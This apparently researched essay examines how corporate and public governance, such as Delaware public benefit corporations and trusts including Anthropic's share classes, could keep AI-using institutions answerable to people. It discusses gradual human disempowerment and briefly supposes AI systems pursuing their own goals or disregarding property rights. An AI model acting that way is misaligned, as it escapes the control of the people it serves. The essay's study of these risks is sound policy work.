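# Governance reforms to keep institutions that use AI answerable to people

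## Why might institutions that run on AI stop answering to people?

Corporate and public governance rules settle who controls an institution, whom its controllers must serve, and what happens when they fail. Most of these rules took shape when people did an institution's work and other people could follow what they had done. Companies, investment funds and public agencies now use artificial intelligence to write software, manage portfolios and draft official decisions. Lawyers, economists and campaigners have proposed or revived reforms to keep these institutions answerable to the people they exist to serve. Some reforms write a public purpose into a company's charter or let a trust appoint its directors. Others give votes to people who save through investment funds, board seats to workers, information to the public, or the final decision to a human official.

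An AI-directing institution is a company, fund or agency that sets the goals and tasks of AI systems. Its beneficiaries are the people it exists to serve, such as savers, workers, customers or citizens. The institution is answerable if it must give reasons to someone who can impose a consequence, so a complaints office that can only listen does not make it answerable.

### Who directs the AI

A company's shareholders provide capital and elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the management. Managers make the other decisions, including most of the important ones about AI, such as which model to buy, what goal to give it, which data it may see and when a person must approve its output. In German stock corporations, a supervisory board appoints and oversees a separate management board. Customers have no role in this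 chain of control, and workers have one only where the law grants it.

An investment fund adds a step between savers and the companies their money is invested in. An index fund, for example, buys shares in every company on a published list, and someone who puts savings into it owns part of the fund rather than part of the companies. The fund's manager normally casts the votes that come with the shares, so a saver can have money in thousands of companies without having a say in any of them.

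Voters elect the politicians who write a public agency's mandate, set its budget and choose its head. Lower-ranking officials select and configure the AI. Courts can overturn an unlawful decision if someone with standing (the legal right to bring that claim) challenges it.

Private institutions are kept answerable in large part by fiduciary duty, the legal duty of someone who manages another's affairs to act with care (to inform themselves before deciding) and loyalty (to put their own interests second). Directors owe this duty to the company and, in much American law, to the shareholders too. Fund managers owe it to their investors. A director who enriches shareholders at customers' expense may break other laws but has usually not breached this duty. American and German courts also defer to directors who acted in good faith on adequate information, so a board that studied an AI system before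 adopting it is unlikely to be held liable if the results turn out badly. The AI system itself has no legal duty to anyone, so the fiduciary duty stays with the people who deploy it.

### How much firms have handed over

Large organisations are adopting AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion are scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22 percent.

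Firms use AI more often than they let it act. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) found that every wholesale firm, 90 percent of retailers and 85 percent of construction firms in its survey limited agents to looking things up. Neither survey measures the share of decisions that AI makes, and a respondent who reports "scaling" may mean only a single department. Still, on this evidence firms have not given up control, and the worry is that competition will push them to do so.

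### The argument from lost dependence

The best-known account of that worry is *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The title refers to people gradually losing influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. Their argument starts with why large institutions serve people as well as they do today.

Institutions answer to people partly because people influence them explicitly, by voting, striking, suing, and choosing which firms to buy from. The rest of the reason is implicit influence, which nobody has to exercise. A company cannot run without staff, so it must offer terms that staff will accept. It also relies on their judgment, and an order that many people must help carry out may reach someone who questions it, slows it down, or refuses. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative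 AI* describes this informal check inside AI laboratories: employees can object, leak, testify, or leave a trail of emails, whereas the work of AI agents leaves its evidence in model calls and logs.

Once AI can do a job better or more cheaply than people, an institution that keeps people in the job is at a disadvantage to rivals that use AI. Managers can therefore replace people with AI while intending only to keep up. This directly reduces people's implicit influence, because the institution loses little when they withhold work it no longer needs. Their explicit influence then falls too. A strike costs an employer nothing if production continues, and most people depend on wages for the income that gives them influence as consumers. People can still vote, but when voters and ministers rely on AI to summarise the evidence and draft the options, AI shapes the choices available to them.

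Losing human influence in one domain then makes it harder to regain in another. Firms with more money and fewer workers can lobby for rules that suit them, and AI-produced media can make handing control to AI seem natural. This can happen even if no AI seeks power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep formal authority but no longer shape what happens. It calls this loss of influence permanent only if people also have no realistic way left to regain it.

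Most governance reforms create explicit rights, but a right needs leverage behind it. People have leverage when they can do something the institution must take into account, such as withholding labour or capital, voting, or suing. If much of today's leverage comes from institutions' dependence on people, the same rights may protect people less once that dependence ends.

How far institutions' dependence on people could fall is partly an economic question. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing power can perform all economically valuable work. As computing expands, the economy automates every task that growth depends on, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income converges to zero. Wages need not be zero in this model, and some inessential work may stay human. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long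 run?*, gives a reason to question the fall in labour's share. Some goods are "human-intrinsic", such as a concert that audiences value partly because people perform it. Demand for these goods may protect people's incomes more than their influence over institutions, because an insurer or a pension fund that runs on AI does not need concerts and so would not be affected if musicians refused to perform.

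People might also lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win on efficiency but their output departs from the values that people working without AI would express, staff would keep their jobs but steer less of the work. This is a conjecture, and counting staff would not be enough to test it.

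### Can property and law do the work that labour did?

The most developed reply is that people can lose their jobs but keep control because they own capital. Tom Davidson argues this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he labels very rough notes. He grants that human wages will disappear. But if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever remains. Owners do not need to understand the new economy, since AI can invest for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, adds a narrower point about the "A-corp", a form of company that contains an AI and has a human owner. The owner will not be inclined to let the AI spend the company's assets on its own goals. For other kinds of disempowerment, the paper points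 to political remedies.

Davidson expects economic power to become highly concentrated among a small number of people, and disputes only that all humans will lose it. He guesses that extreme concentration, or a catastrophe from AI that developers failed to align, is ten times more likely than a future in which developers get AI to do what people intend and all humans lose power anyway. Whether a few people keep power or nobody does matters little to most customers and workers, because a company can stop answering to them whether AI systems run it faithfully for a small circle of owners or for nobody in particular.

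Ownership of capital is already concentrated. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (late 2025), Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The coefficient runs from 0, for perfect equality, to 1, when one person has everything. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 percent held no stocks in 2022. Private firms, which few ordinary savers can buy into, hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

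Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, doubts that even today's owners would stay in charge. Europe's landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, but lost its dominance within one or two centuries because the new fortunes grew in sectors where it had not invested. If newcomers capture a fraction *f* of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share after *n* rounds is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Their share falls to half after 69 rounds if *f* is 1 percent, and to about 3 percent after five rounds if *f* is 50 percent, which Millidge thinks is if anything too low for past economies.

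The analogy is imperfect because the industrialists who overtook the landowners were people. AI systems could disempower humanity through the same dilution only if they owned what they gained, which the law does not currently allow. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to change the law, since owners can let AI make money unsupervised and still keep the profit.

Millidge also argues that owners control little of what they own, a point that doesn't depend on any property of AI and bears more closely on corporate governance. Managers know the business from inside, while an investor with stakes in hundreds of companies has neither the time nor the incentive to study any one of them, so ownership mostly protects investors against the worst abuses. If AI systems manage companies and make decisions faster than any investor can read about them, owners could lose practical control long before they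 lose their shares.

The property reply also depends on conditions that its users often leave unstated. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several: humans remain the main holders of capital, they can still make sensible investment decisions when AI outmatches them, everyone respects private property at any scale, and a working government can collect taxes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) acknowledges that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights altogether, then analyses policy on the assumption that this does not happen. Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, complains that economists tend to adjust the parameters while assuming that the structure of society stays the same. Someone who lives only on dividends, unlike a worker who loses her savings, also has no wages to fall back on if the law fails, and the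 courts that protect dividends belong to states that may come to need their citizens less.

### Can AI make institutions easier to check?

Institutions escape scrutiny partly because it takes a lot of work. Somebody has to read the accounts, the minutes and the code, and AI greatly reduces that work. Davidson thinks that many problems of overseeing the state could be fixable if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a proposal for automated oversight of institutions that run on AI agents. Software would read the agents' logs, test them against specific commitments, issue signed verdicts and pass serious violations to humans, regulators or the public. Agents might even be easier to inspect than human workers, since a log can record every step an agent takes, while a conversation in a corridor leaves no record. But the logs have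 to be complete, the institution has to hand them over, and the checker has to be reliable and independent of the institution.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives a reason to think people will lose control of information before they lose the final decision. China's emperors kept the final decision but could not read everything. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and therefore which problems counted as urgent. Niu finds the same structure where AI retrieves and ranks information and drafts documents. Approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it, so a person still signs off while the judgement moves to whatever prepared the draft.

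Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that higher state capacity and digitalisation were associated with lower public visibility of AI failures, after allowing for the growth of each country's AI sector. Capable bureaucracies may be handling failures out of public view, or they may just have fewer of them. We can't determine which from counts of public incidents.

Even cheap tools may go unused. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms keep the gains from automation and pass the risk of rare catastrophes on to others. Without shared means of verification and liability rules that put a price on that risk, it predicts a "Hollow Economy" with high measured activity but little human control. Information alone also does not make an institution answerable. Citizens who know what an agency did wrong still need a court, an election or some other way to impose consequences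 that the agency cannot ignore.

### Would people let it happen?

The sociological objection is that these institutions would not stop answering to people. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario only makes things worse, and that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real technologies provoke movements, counter-movements and conflict, and Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives. His historical parallels, which he says are illustrative, show that people can redirect a technology but not that they will. Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help.

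Strikes and boycotts give people leverage as long as employers need staff and shops need customers who earn wages. If that need falls faster than public alarm grows, then by the time people understand the problem better, they will have less to bargain with. This is a reason to win rights early, provided that nobody can quietly take them away later.

### Five questions and a shrinking firm

Whether a particular reform would survive these pressures depends on the answers to five questions.

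- Who is the beneficiary? A duty to "society" has no particular person behind it, while a duty to the savers in a named fund does.
- What right do they hold? It may be a right to information, to consultation, to a vote, to a veto or to sue.
- What leverage backs it? The right may rest on human labour, on human attention, on ownership or on the power of the state, and AI affects each of these differently.
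- Who enforces it? Sometimes the beneficiary can go to court. Sometimes only a regulator or the institution's own board can act.
- Who can remove it? A parliament, a majority of shareholders, or managers who move the company abroad may be able to end it.

An ordinary share gives its holder a vote on who sits on the board. Capital backs this right and courts enforce it, though a legislature could abolish it and founders can outvote ordinary shareholders by holding shares with extra votes. The right doesn't depend on the company employing anybody, so ownership looks like a sturdier source of influence than labour as automation proceeds. But it does depend on shareholders being attentive, and a company that can finance itself from profits has less reason to seek their support.

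An imaginary German company provides a harder test of rights that rest on labour. It turns over 600 million euros a year and employs 2,400 people in Germany. As AI takes over their work, the German workforce falls to 300 while turnover stays the same. Because turnover is constant, the company matters as much to its customers as before, and any change in workers' rights comes from the headcount alone.

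The example goes beyond the current evidence. The company has revenue below $1 billion, and Tinkoff and colleagues found no growth in the scaling of agents among organisations of that size. The example also shows only one possible path. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and machines, finds that under some conditions firms shed people continuously, as this one does. Under others, an industry splits into human-only and machine-only firms, and the human-only firms disappear once machine production becomes cheaper. The workers' rights disappear with their employer, and its customers move to a firm that never had a workforce to answer to.

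## Does a public purpose in the charter bind a company?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, its founding legal document, names a public benefit that directors must balance against shareholders' financial interests. The form changes what the company is supposed to aim for, but shareholders still own the company, control it by electing its board, and receive its profits. The form's legal force doesn't depend on how many people the company employs.

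Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or soon plan to. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) names three listed PBCs: the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, which converted in 2021, eight years after going public. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI are also PBCs, with further arrangements of their own.

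### What the statute asks of directors

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter (sections 361 to 368) requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Section 362 defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on some category of people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Artistic, medical, religious and technological effects all qualify. Founders can therefore choose a group as small as one clinic's patients or as large as humanity.

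Section 365 requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. The second group includes workers and customers, even if the charter names an unrelated benefit. But the section sets no weights or minimums for these interests, so a board that gives customers a little weight and shareholders a great deal has arguably done what the law requires.

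Directors also have strong protection. They satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director an interested party. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so the failure normally counts as carelessness at worst. Delaware companies commonly adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though it cannot cover bad faith or disloyalty.

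Section 366 requires the board to send shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore judges the company by standards it chose itself. The company need not publish the statement, use outside standards or obtain outside certification. McDonnell (2018), in *From Duty and Disclosure to Power and Participation in Social Enterprise*, adds that outsiders have no agreed measures for comparing companies' social performance. The legal scholar Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, regards monitoring as the hardest part of any rule that a company sets for itself. He points out that in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022,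 insiders knew of the failure well before outsiders did.

A company enters or leaves the form by amending its charter. At first, an existing company needed the votes of 90 percent of its shares to convert. The Delaware General Assembly also gave dissenting shareholders appraisal rights, which let them have a court value their shares and make the company pay them that amount. Lawmakers lowered that threshold to two-thirds in 2015, and leaving the form also took two-thirds. In 2020 they abolished these special votes and appraisal rights. Now companies follow the ordinary procedure for charter amendments, in which the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it. Unless the charter sets a higher threshold, that procedure is enough to remove a public purpose.

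### A purpose that its beneficiaries cannot enforce

The statute requires the company to name the people it exists to help, but gives them no claim or standing to complain if it stops helping them. Under section 365, directors do not owe a person a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct.

Under section 367, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. For an unlisted PBC worth $10 billion, the threshold is $200 million, and it drops to $2 million when the company lists. Ordinary Delaware companies have no such minimum for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf, as the open casebook H2O notes. A PBC's directors must weigh more interests than other directors,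 but fewer shareholders can sue them over how they do it. People who save through an index fund normally cannot sue, because the fund is the shareholder.

McDonnell doubts that shareholders will protect other people's interests well, even when they can sue. They often know too little about how the company treats its workers or customers, and they have little reason to act if their own returns are sound. He calls the underlying problem the "separation of benefit and control", a phrase from fellow legal scholar Emily Winston.

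Trust law is stricter about purposes that nobody can enforce. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, decided in 1804 and upheld on appeal in 1805, a woman had left property to the bishop for whatever benevolent and liberal purposes he saw fit. The English court held the trust invalid because benevolence was wider than the legal meaning of charity and no identifiable person could ask a judge to enforce the trust. The property went to her next of kin. The case gave rise to the beneficiary principle, under which a private trust normally fails unless it has a beneficiary able to enforce it. Exceptions include trusts for the upkeep of a grave, and some jurisdictions accept a trust for a purpose if its founder appoints someone to enforce it.

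Charities don't need such a beneficiary because the state can enforce their purpose. Pileri's *Democratizing the Fourth Sector* explains that a charity's beneficiaries usually play no part in running it, but state attorneys general and the federal tax authority can hold it to its public purpose. The Delaware subchapter gives no public official a comparable role. The bishop's trust failed because it had no enforcer, but a PBC can carry on for decades without anyone enforcing its purpose because it has shareholders who want the company to continue.

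### The first court ruling

Thirteen years passed before a Delaware court ruled on the duties of PBC directors. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and ran short of cash in early 2025. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that advises PBCs, recounts the facts. Two funds already held $108.9 million of MPower's debt and about a quarter of its common stock. They offered new finance on terms that included a right to convert old and new debt into shares at $2.25 each, far below the price in the company's 2021 funding round. Full conversion would give them 85 percent of the company. A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, then approved the deal without a shareholder vote, and other shareholders sued.

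Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claim on July 29, 2026. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested but argued that it was badly informed, because its adviser had not searched seriously for other sources of money. Cook held that a plaintiff must plead facts showing that directors failed to inform themselves about all three of the interests they have to balance, and this argument concerned only the shareholders' finances. The complaint used the words "public benefit" once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. The plaintiffs did not try the third route, which was to show waste, a deal so one-sided that no reasonable person would enter into it.

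The court thought MPower's charter would probably have protected the committee members from damages in any case, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

It is still unclear whether a well-drafted claim would succeed. Morrison Foerster infers from the court's reasoning that directors accused of being uninformed might defeat the claim by showing that they considered any one of the three interests. If later judges agree, a board that considered only the shareholders' return could still count as informed. The firm nonetheless advises boards to consider all three and record this in the minutes.

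In court, shareholders complained that directors had given away too much of the company, but nobody represented the students.

### Replacing a service department with AI

Suppose the shrinking firm were a listed Delaware PBC instead of a German company, and its charter named reliable help for customers as its public benefit. The board replaces the customer service staff with an AI system. Costs fall and profits rise. The system answers within seconds but resolves fewer complaints, and some customers never receive money the company owes them.

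A customer can sue for the money, and may have a claim under consumer law, but cannot rely on the charter. A dismissed employee has whatever rights employment law provides. Customers who buy shares afterwards normally cannot sue on the company's behalf, because shareholders who bring such a suit must have held shares when the board made the decision. That leaves existing shareholders with at least $2 million of stock between them, who would be challenging a decision that has just made their shares more valuable. A fund with a social mandate might sue, or an investor who expects the poor service to drive customers away eventually.

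These shareholders would then have to show one of three things.

- The directors had a conflict of interest. A director who owned the AI supplier would have one. A director who simply held a lot of the company's own stock would not.
- The directors were uninformed. The plaintiffs would need facts suggesting that the board never looked properly at what the change would do to customers. If the minutes include a paper forecasting that fewer complaints would be resolved, this claim probably fails. The document that proves the directors foresaw the harm also helps to prove that they were informed.
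- The decision was waste. This is close to hopeless when profits have gone up.

Even if the plaintiffs win, they are unlikely to get damages. They can realistically expect only a court order requiring the board to reconsider, and the board can then make the same decision and document its reasons better.

AI also makes the board's defence easier. A system that can handle complaints can also draft a thorough paper on the interests of customers, workers and shareholders. Directors who approve that paper after ten minutes leave much the same record as directors who debated the question all day. The biennial statement may also reveal little, because a board that has chosen response time as its standard can report the new system as a success.

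A more demanding charter would help. It could treat a failure to balance as disloyalty, as section 365 allows, which would expose directors to damages. Or it could guarantee that any customer with an unresolved complaint can reach a person with authority to settle it. A breach of that guarantee would be obvious, unlike a failure to balance, which is very hard to prove. Enforcement would still depend on shareholders, though, and a majority of them could vote to delete the clause if the board proposed it.

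### Refusing a rich buyer

The case for the form is strongest when someone offers a great deal of money for the company. Under Delaware's Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary company who have decided to sell control must try to get the best price for shareholders. In *Drakes Landing*, Cook considered that aim inconsistent with a PBC's balancing duty. He left open whether judges should still examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions. He did not need either point to decide the case, so later courts are free to differ. Lawyers already call the form a "sweet pill", by analogy with the poison pill, which lets a board dilute an unwelcome buyer's stake.

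Gadinis used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to illustrate to Ortutay the advantage of being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth. Had Twitter been a PBC, the law could have required the directors to consider more than the price.

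In *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023) argue that Twitter's board had a choice about selling to Musk. Twitter had adopted a poison pill, and until it signed a merger agreement, Delaware law gave the directors broad freedom to reject his offer as inadequate or as a threat to the company's culture. They could also have refused to sign without better severance terms for staff. No rival bidder was offering a similar price, so the duty to prefer a higher bid would not have stopped them. The directors approved the sale unanimously. Shareholders other than Musk gained more than $10 billion over the market price before the deal, but as far as the record shows, Twitter's leaders did not ask for even an informal promise about employees or the company's stated values.

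Gadinis's example therefore overstates how tightly the law bound Twitter, but PBC status would still have given its board more options. An ordinary board that wants to protect a mission has to refuse to sell, or defend its resistance in terms that fit its duty to shareholders. A PBC board can agree to a sale and still choose the lower of two bids because that buyer will look after the users, so it can't claim that the law made it take the higher one. The PBC statute allows a board to refuse a deal but doesn't require it to. MPower's directors handed control to two lenders, although the statute would have protected them if they had refused.

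Shareholders who want the money can also replace directors who refuse it. How long a board can keep refusing depends on who elects it, which the public benefit corporation statute does not change.

### Would directors use the freedom?

The dispute over Twitter is part of a wider dispute about stakeholder governance, the idea that company leaders should look after employees, customers, suppliers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement committing its signatories to deliver value to all of these groups. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) asked 173 of the companies whose chief executives had signed who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive and one said the board. Boards normally vote on important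 changes of direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the signatories did not expect to change much. The evidence is weaker because most companies did not reply, but the Roundtable's president supported the same conclusion when he explained the lack of board votes by saying that most signatories believed they already ran their companies this way.

Bebchuk and Tallarita's main argument is that directors and chief executives have little to gain from using their discretion to help workers at shareholders' expense. Their pay, their prospects of another job and the threat of a takeover all push them to raise shareholder value. Outsiders could rarely tell whether a board had balanced interests honestly, because company decisions are complex and the board has most of the information. McDonnell argues that directors of benefit corporations have so many interests to consider that they can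 justify almost any decision as serving one of them.

The closest statistical evidence comes from constituency statutes, laws that a majority of American states passed in the 1980s and 1990s and that let directors consider stakeholders when a buyer approaches. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita examined more than 100 public companies that were subject to these statutes and were acquired between 2000 and 2019. In a second study, they examined more than 120 acquisitions from the first two years of the Covid pandemic. They report that in both studies, company leaders generally disregarded stakeholders when negotiating the terms.

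Some of the statutes required directors to consider stakeholders and others only permitted it, but Bebchuk and Tallarita report no difference in what the leaders did. A duty to consider stakeholders, which PBC directors also have, thus seems to have added nothing to permission. The comparison with PBCs is imperfect, though. By Gadinis's account, the court held in *Drakes Landing* that directors of ordinary Delaware companies must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, so becoming a PBC is a bigger legal change than turning a permission into a duty. A PBC's founders or shareholders have also chosen a public purpose, unlike the companies in these samples, and people who believe in that purpose may seek seats on its board. Leaders also have least reason to keep staff and customers content during a sale, so these studies may miss better treatment in ordinary years. Two dozen listed PBCs, some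 only recently converted, are too few to settle the matter statistically.

Bebchuk and Tallarita go further and argue that stakeholder governance is harmful. They say it would make corporate leaders less accountable to shareholders, the only group able to discipline them, and would raise hopes that delay laws with real force, such as labour protection, consumer regulation and carbon taxes. The accountability objection applies only partly to PBCs, because their shareholders keep every vote they had before. The objection about delay is harder to dismiss, because a government that believes companies have already bound themselves to the public good has less reason to regulate them.

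AI sharpens the disagreement. The Business Roundtable maintained that the interests of all stakeholders are "inseparable in the long term". That is roughly true while a company depends on its staff, but less so once AI does most of the work. As the workforce shrinks, consideration for the remaining workers would have to come largely from the duty to balance stakeholders' interests. Workers would then rely on that duty most in the cases where the evidence that such duties change behaviour is weakest.

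### How companies let go of a mission

People often confuse PBC status, which is a legal form, with B Corp certification, which comes from B Lab, a private non-profit that audits companies' effects on workers, customers, communities and the environment. Pileri reports that a certified company had to write a public purpose into its charter, report on its performance and pay up to $50,000 a year, and that there were more than 3,100 such companies in 2019. B Lab looked at how a company listened to its employees and customers but did not require it to give them a formal role. B Lab could withdraw its label but had no power to replace a company's board or stop a decision.

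Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was a certified B Corp but had not adopted the legal form of a benefit corporation. It raised $267 million when it went public in April 2015 and promised to run the business with its employees, neighbours, members and partners in mind. In 2017, citing market and financial pressure, the board dismissed the chief executive and laid off staff. It also dismantled the team that oversaw the company's social and environmental impact. Management then let the certification lapse. Public shareholders had pressed for the change, and many on the board thought the social goals stood in the way of profit. The craftspeople who made their living on the site had no vote on these decisions.

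Pileri notes that two other certified companies kept their status after going public, and that the cosmetics company Natura was already listed when it obtained certification. Becoming a PBC probably would not have saved Etsy's mission. Its directors made the cuts themselves after looking at the finances, and section 365 would easily protect a decision of that kind.

Musk's AI company xAI gave up the legal form itself. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its effects on society and the environment every year and to publish a report. Delaware requires considerably less. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites a CNBC story, based on state records, that the company had ended its benefit status by May 2024. Musk was in litigation with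 OpenAI at the time. The press did not report the change until the following year, so for months anyone relying on the earlier coverage would have believed that the duty still applied.

The duty may not have affected what xAI built. Gadinis observes that the company relies heavily on advertising income, which grows when its chatbot holds people's attention, and that a less restrained chatbot does this better. This commercial pressure was the same before and after the filing.

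### Giving the beneficiaries some power

McDonnell and Pileri both conclude that duties and reports are too weak, and that the people a company claims to serve should have power inside it. McDonnell suggests that employees, customers or neighbours could elect directors, sit on a committee that can veto certain decisions, or only give advice. He would leave the choice to each company, with tax benefits and lighter regulation as encouragement, because a single compulsory structure would suit some companies badly. He acknowledges that groups with conflicting interests slow decisions down, that managers may withhold information from bodies they don't control, and that investors may refuse to fund a company in which their votes count for less.

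Pileri wants companies to identify their beneficiaries clearly and involve them from designing the business to evaluating its results. One of his proposals would reverse the Delaware rule by letting beneficiaries sue when a company fails to deliver the benefit it promised. His evidence comes from American anti-poverty programmes. A 1964 law called for the "maximum feasible participation" of poor communities in running them. Results varied, and critics blamed the rule for cumbersome programmes that failed to end poverty. The successful programmes tended to have independent local organisations that sat on the governing board and took part in evaluation. They show that participation can work when it comes with real authority, but because these were public programmes with public money, they offer little evidence of how investors would react.

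For a company that runs on AI, it matters a good deal which beneficiaries get the power. If the shrinking firm gave its employees a board seat, a seat created to represent 2,400 people would eventually represent 300. The firm has as many customers as before, and a seat for them would rest on its need for their money, which automation does not remove. But customers don't know one another and have no union or workplace in which to organise. Many deal with the firm only a few times a year, which gives them little reason to study the candidates. Unless someone pays for an independent body to assess the candidates on customers' behalf, management's preferred candidate will probably win.

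## Can a trust or foundation hold an AI company to its purpose?

As long as shareholders elect the board, they can replace directors who put a public purpose ahead of profit. Some companies therefore let a trust or foundation choose directors. In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it for named beneficiaries or a stated purpose. A foundation is an organisation with a purpose and assets but no owners. Either can hold shares that carry the right to appoint directors or veto certain decisions, while others provide most of the capital and collect most of the profit.

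Delaware law lets a company issue classes of shares with different rights, so it can easily give only one class the power to elect directors and only another the right to dividends. The people who choose the directors then gain nothing personally when the company puts profit ahead of its purpose. But they gain nothing from defending the purpose either, so much depends on who they are, what they know and who can remove them.

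### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It expected to keep about $117 billion of the money it raised, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The company's charter defines its public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of shares.

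| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9 percent of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
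| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats, so the founders can choose those three directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elects the other four, though Zinner notes that one of the four needs a further approval. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of the stock, in shares with no general vote. The founders' voting percentage stays the same however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

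This structure fixes one weakness of the ordinary public benefit corporation, which can delete its purpose with the approval of its board and the holders of a bare majority of voting shares. At Anthropic, the founders hold that majority, and the Trust chooses most of the board, which would have to propose the change.

According to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter also required it to tell the Trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus.

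Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He expects the founders largely to run Anthropic while they stay, and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left. If AI takes over most of the employees' work, the power to decide whether the founders can overrule the Trust passes to a smaller group, whom management hires and can dismiss.

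Much of this became public only with the listing. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the Trust. It inferred that any such power lay in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic also had not published a voting agreement that might have bound the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Two weeks later, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. The prospectus then revealed the founders' special share and how the trustees choose their successors. The Trust does not have to make public filings of its own, so its reasons for choosing one director over another can stay private.

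Ortutay reports that Anthropic has also pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have committed to donate 80 percent of their wealth. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's value at $1 trillion, which would make 5 percent worth $50 billion. According to Bilanz, the fund's possible uses are broad, since it could give to non-profits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. The fund may do a great deal of good, but receiving a grant does not give a charity the power to remove a director.

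### OpenAI's foundation

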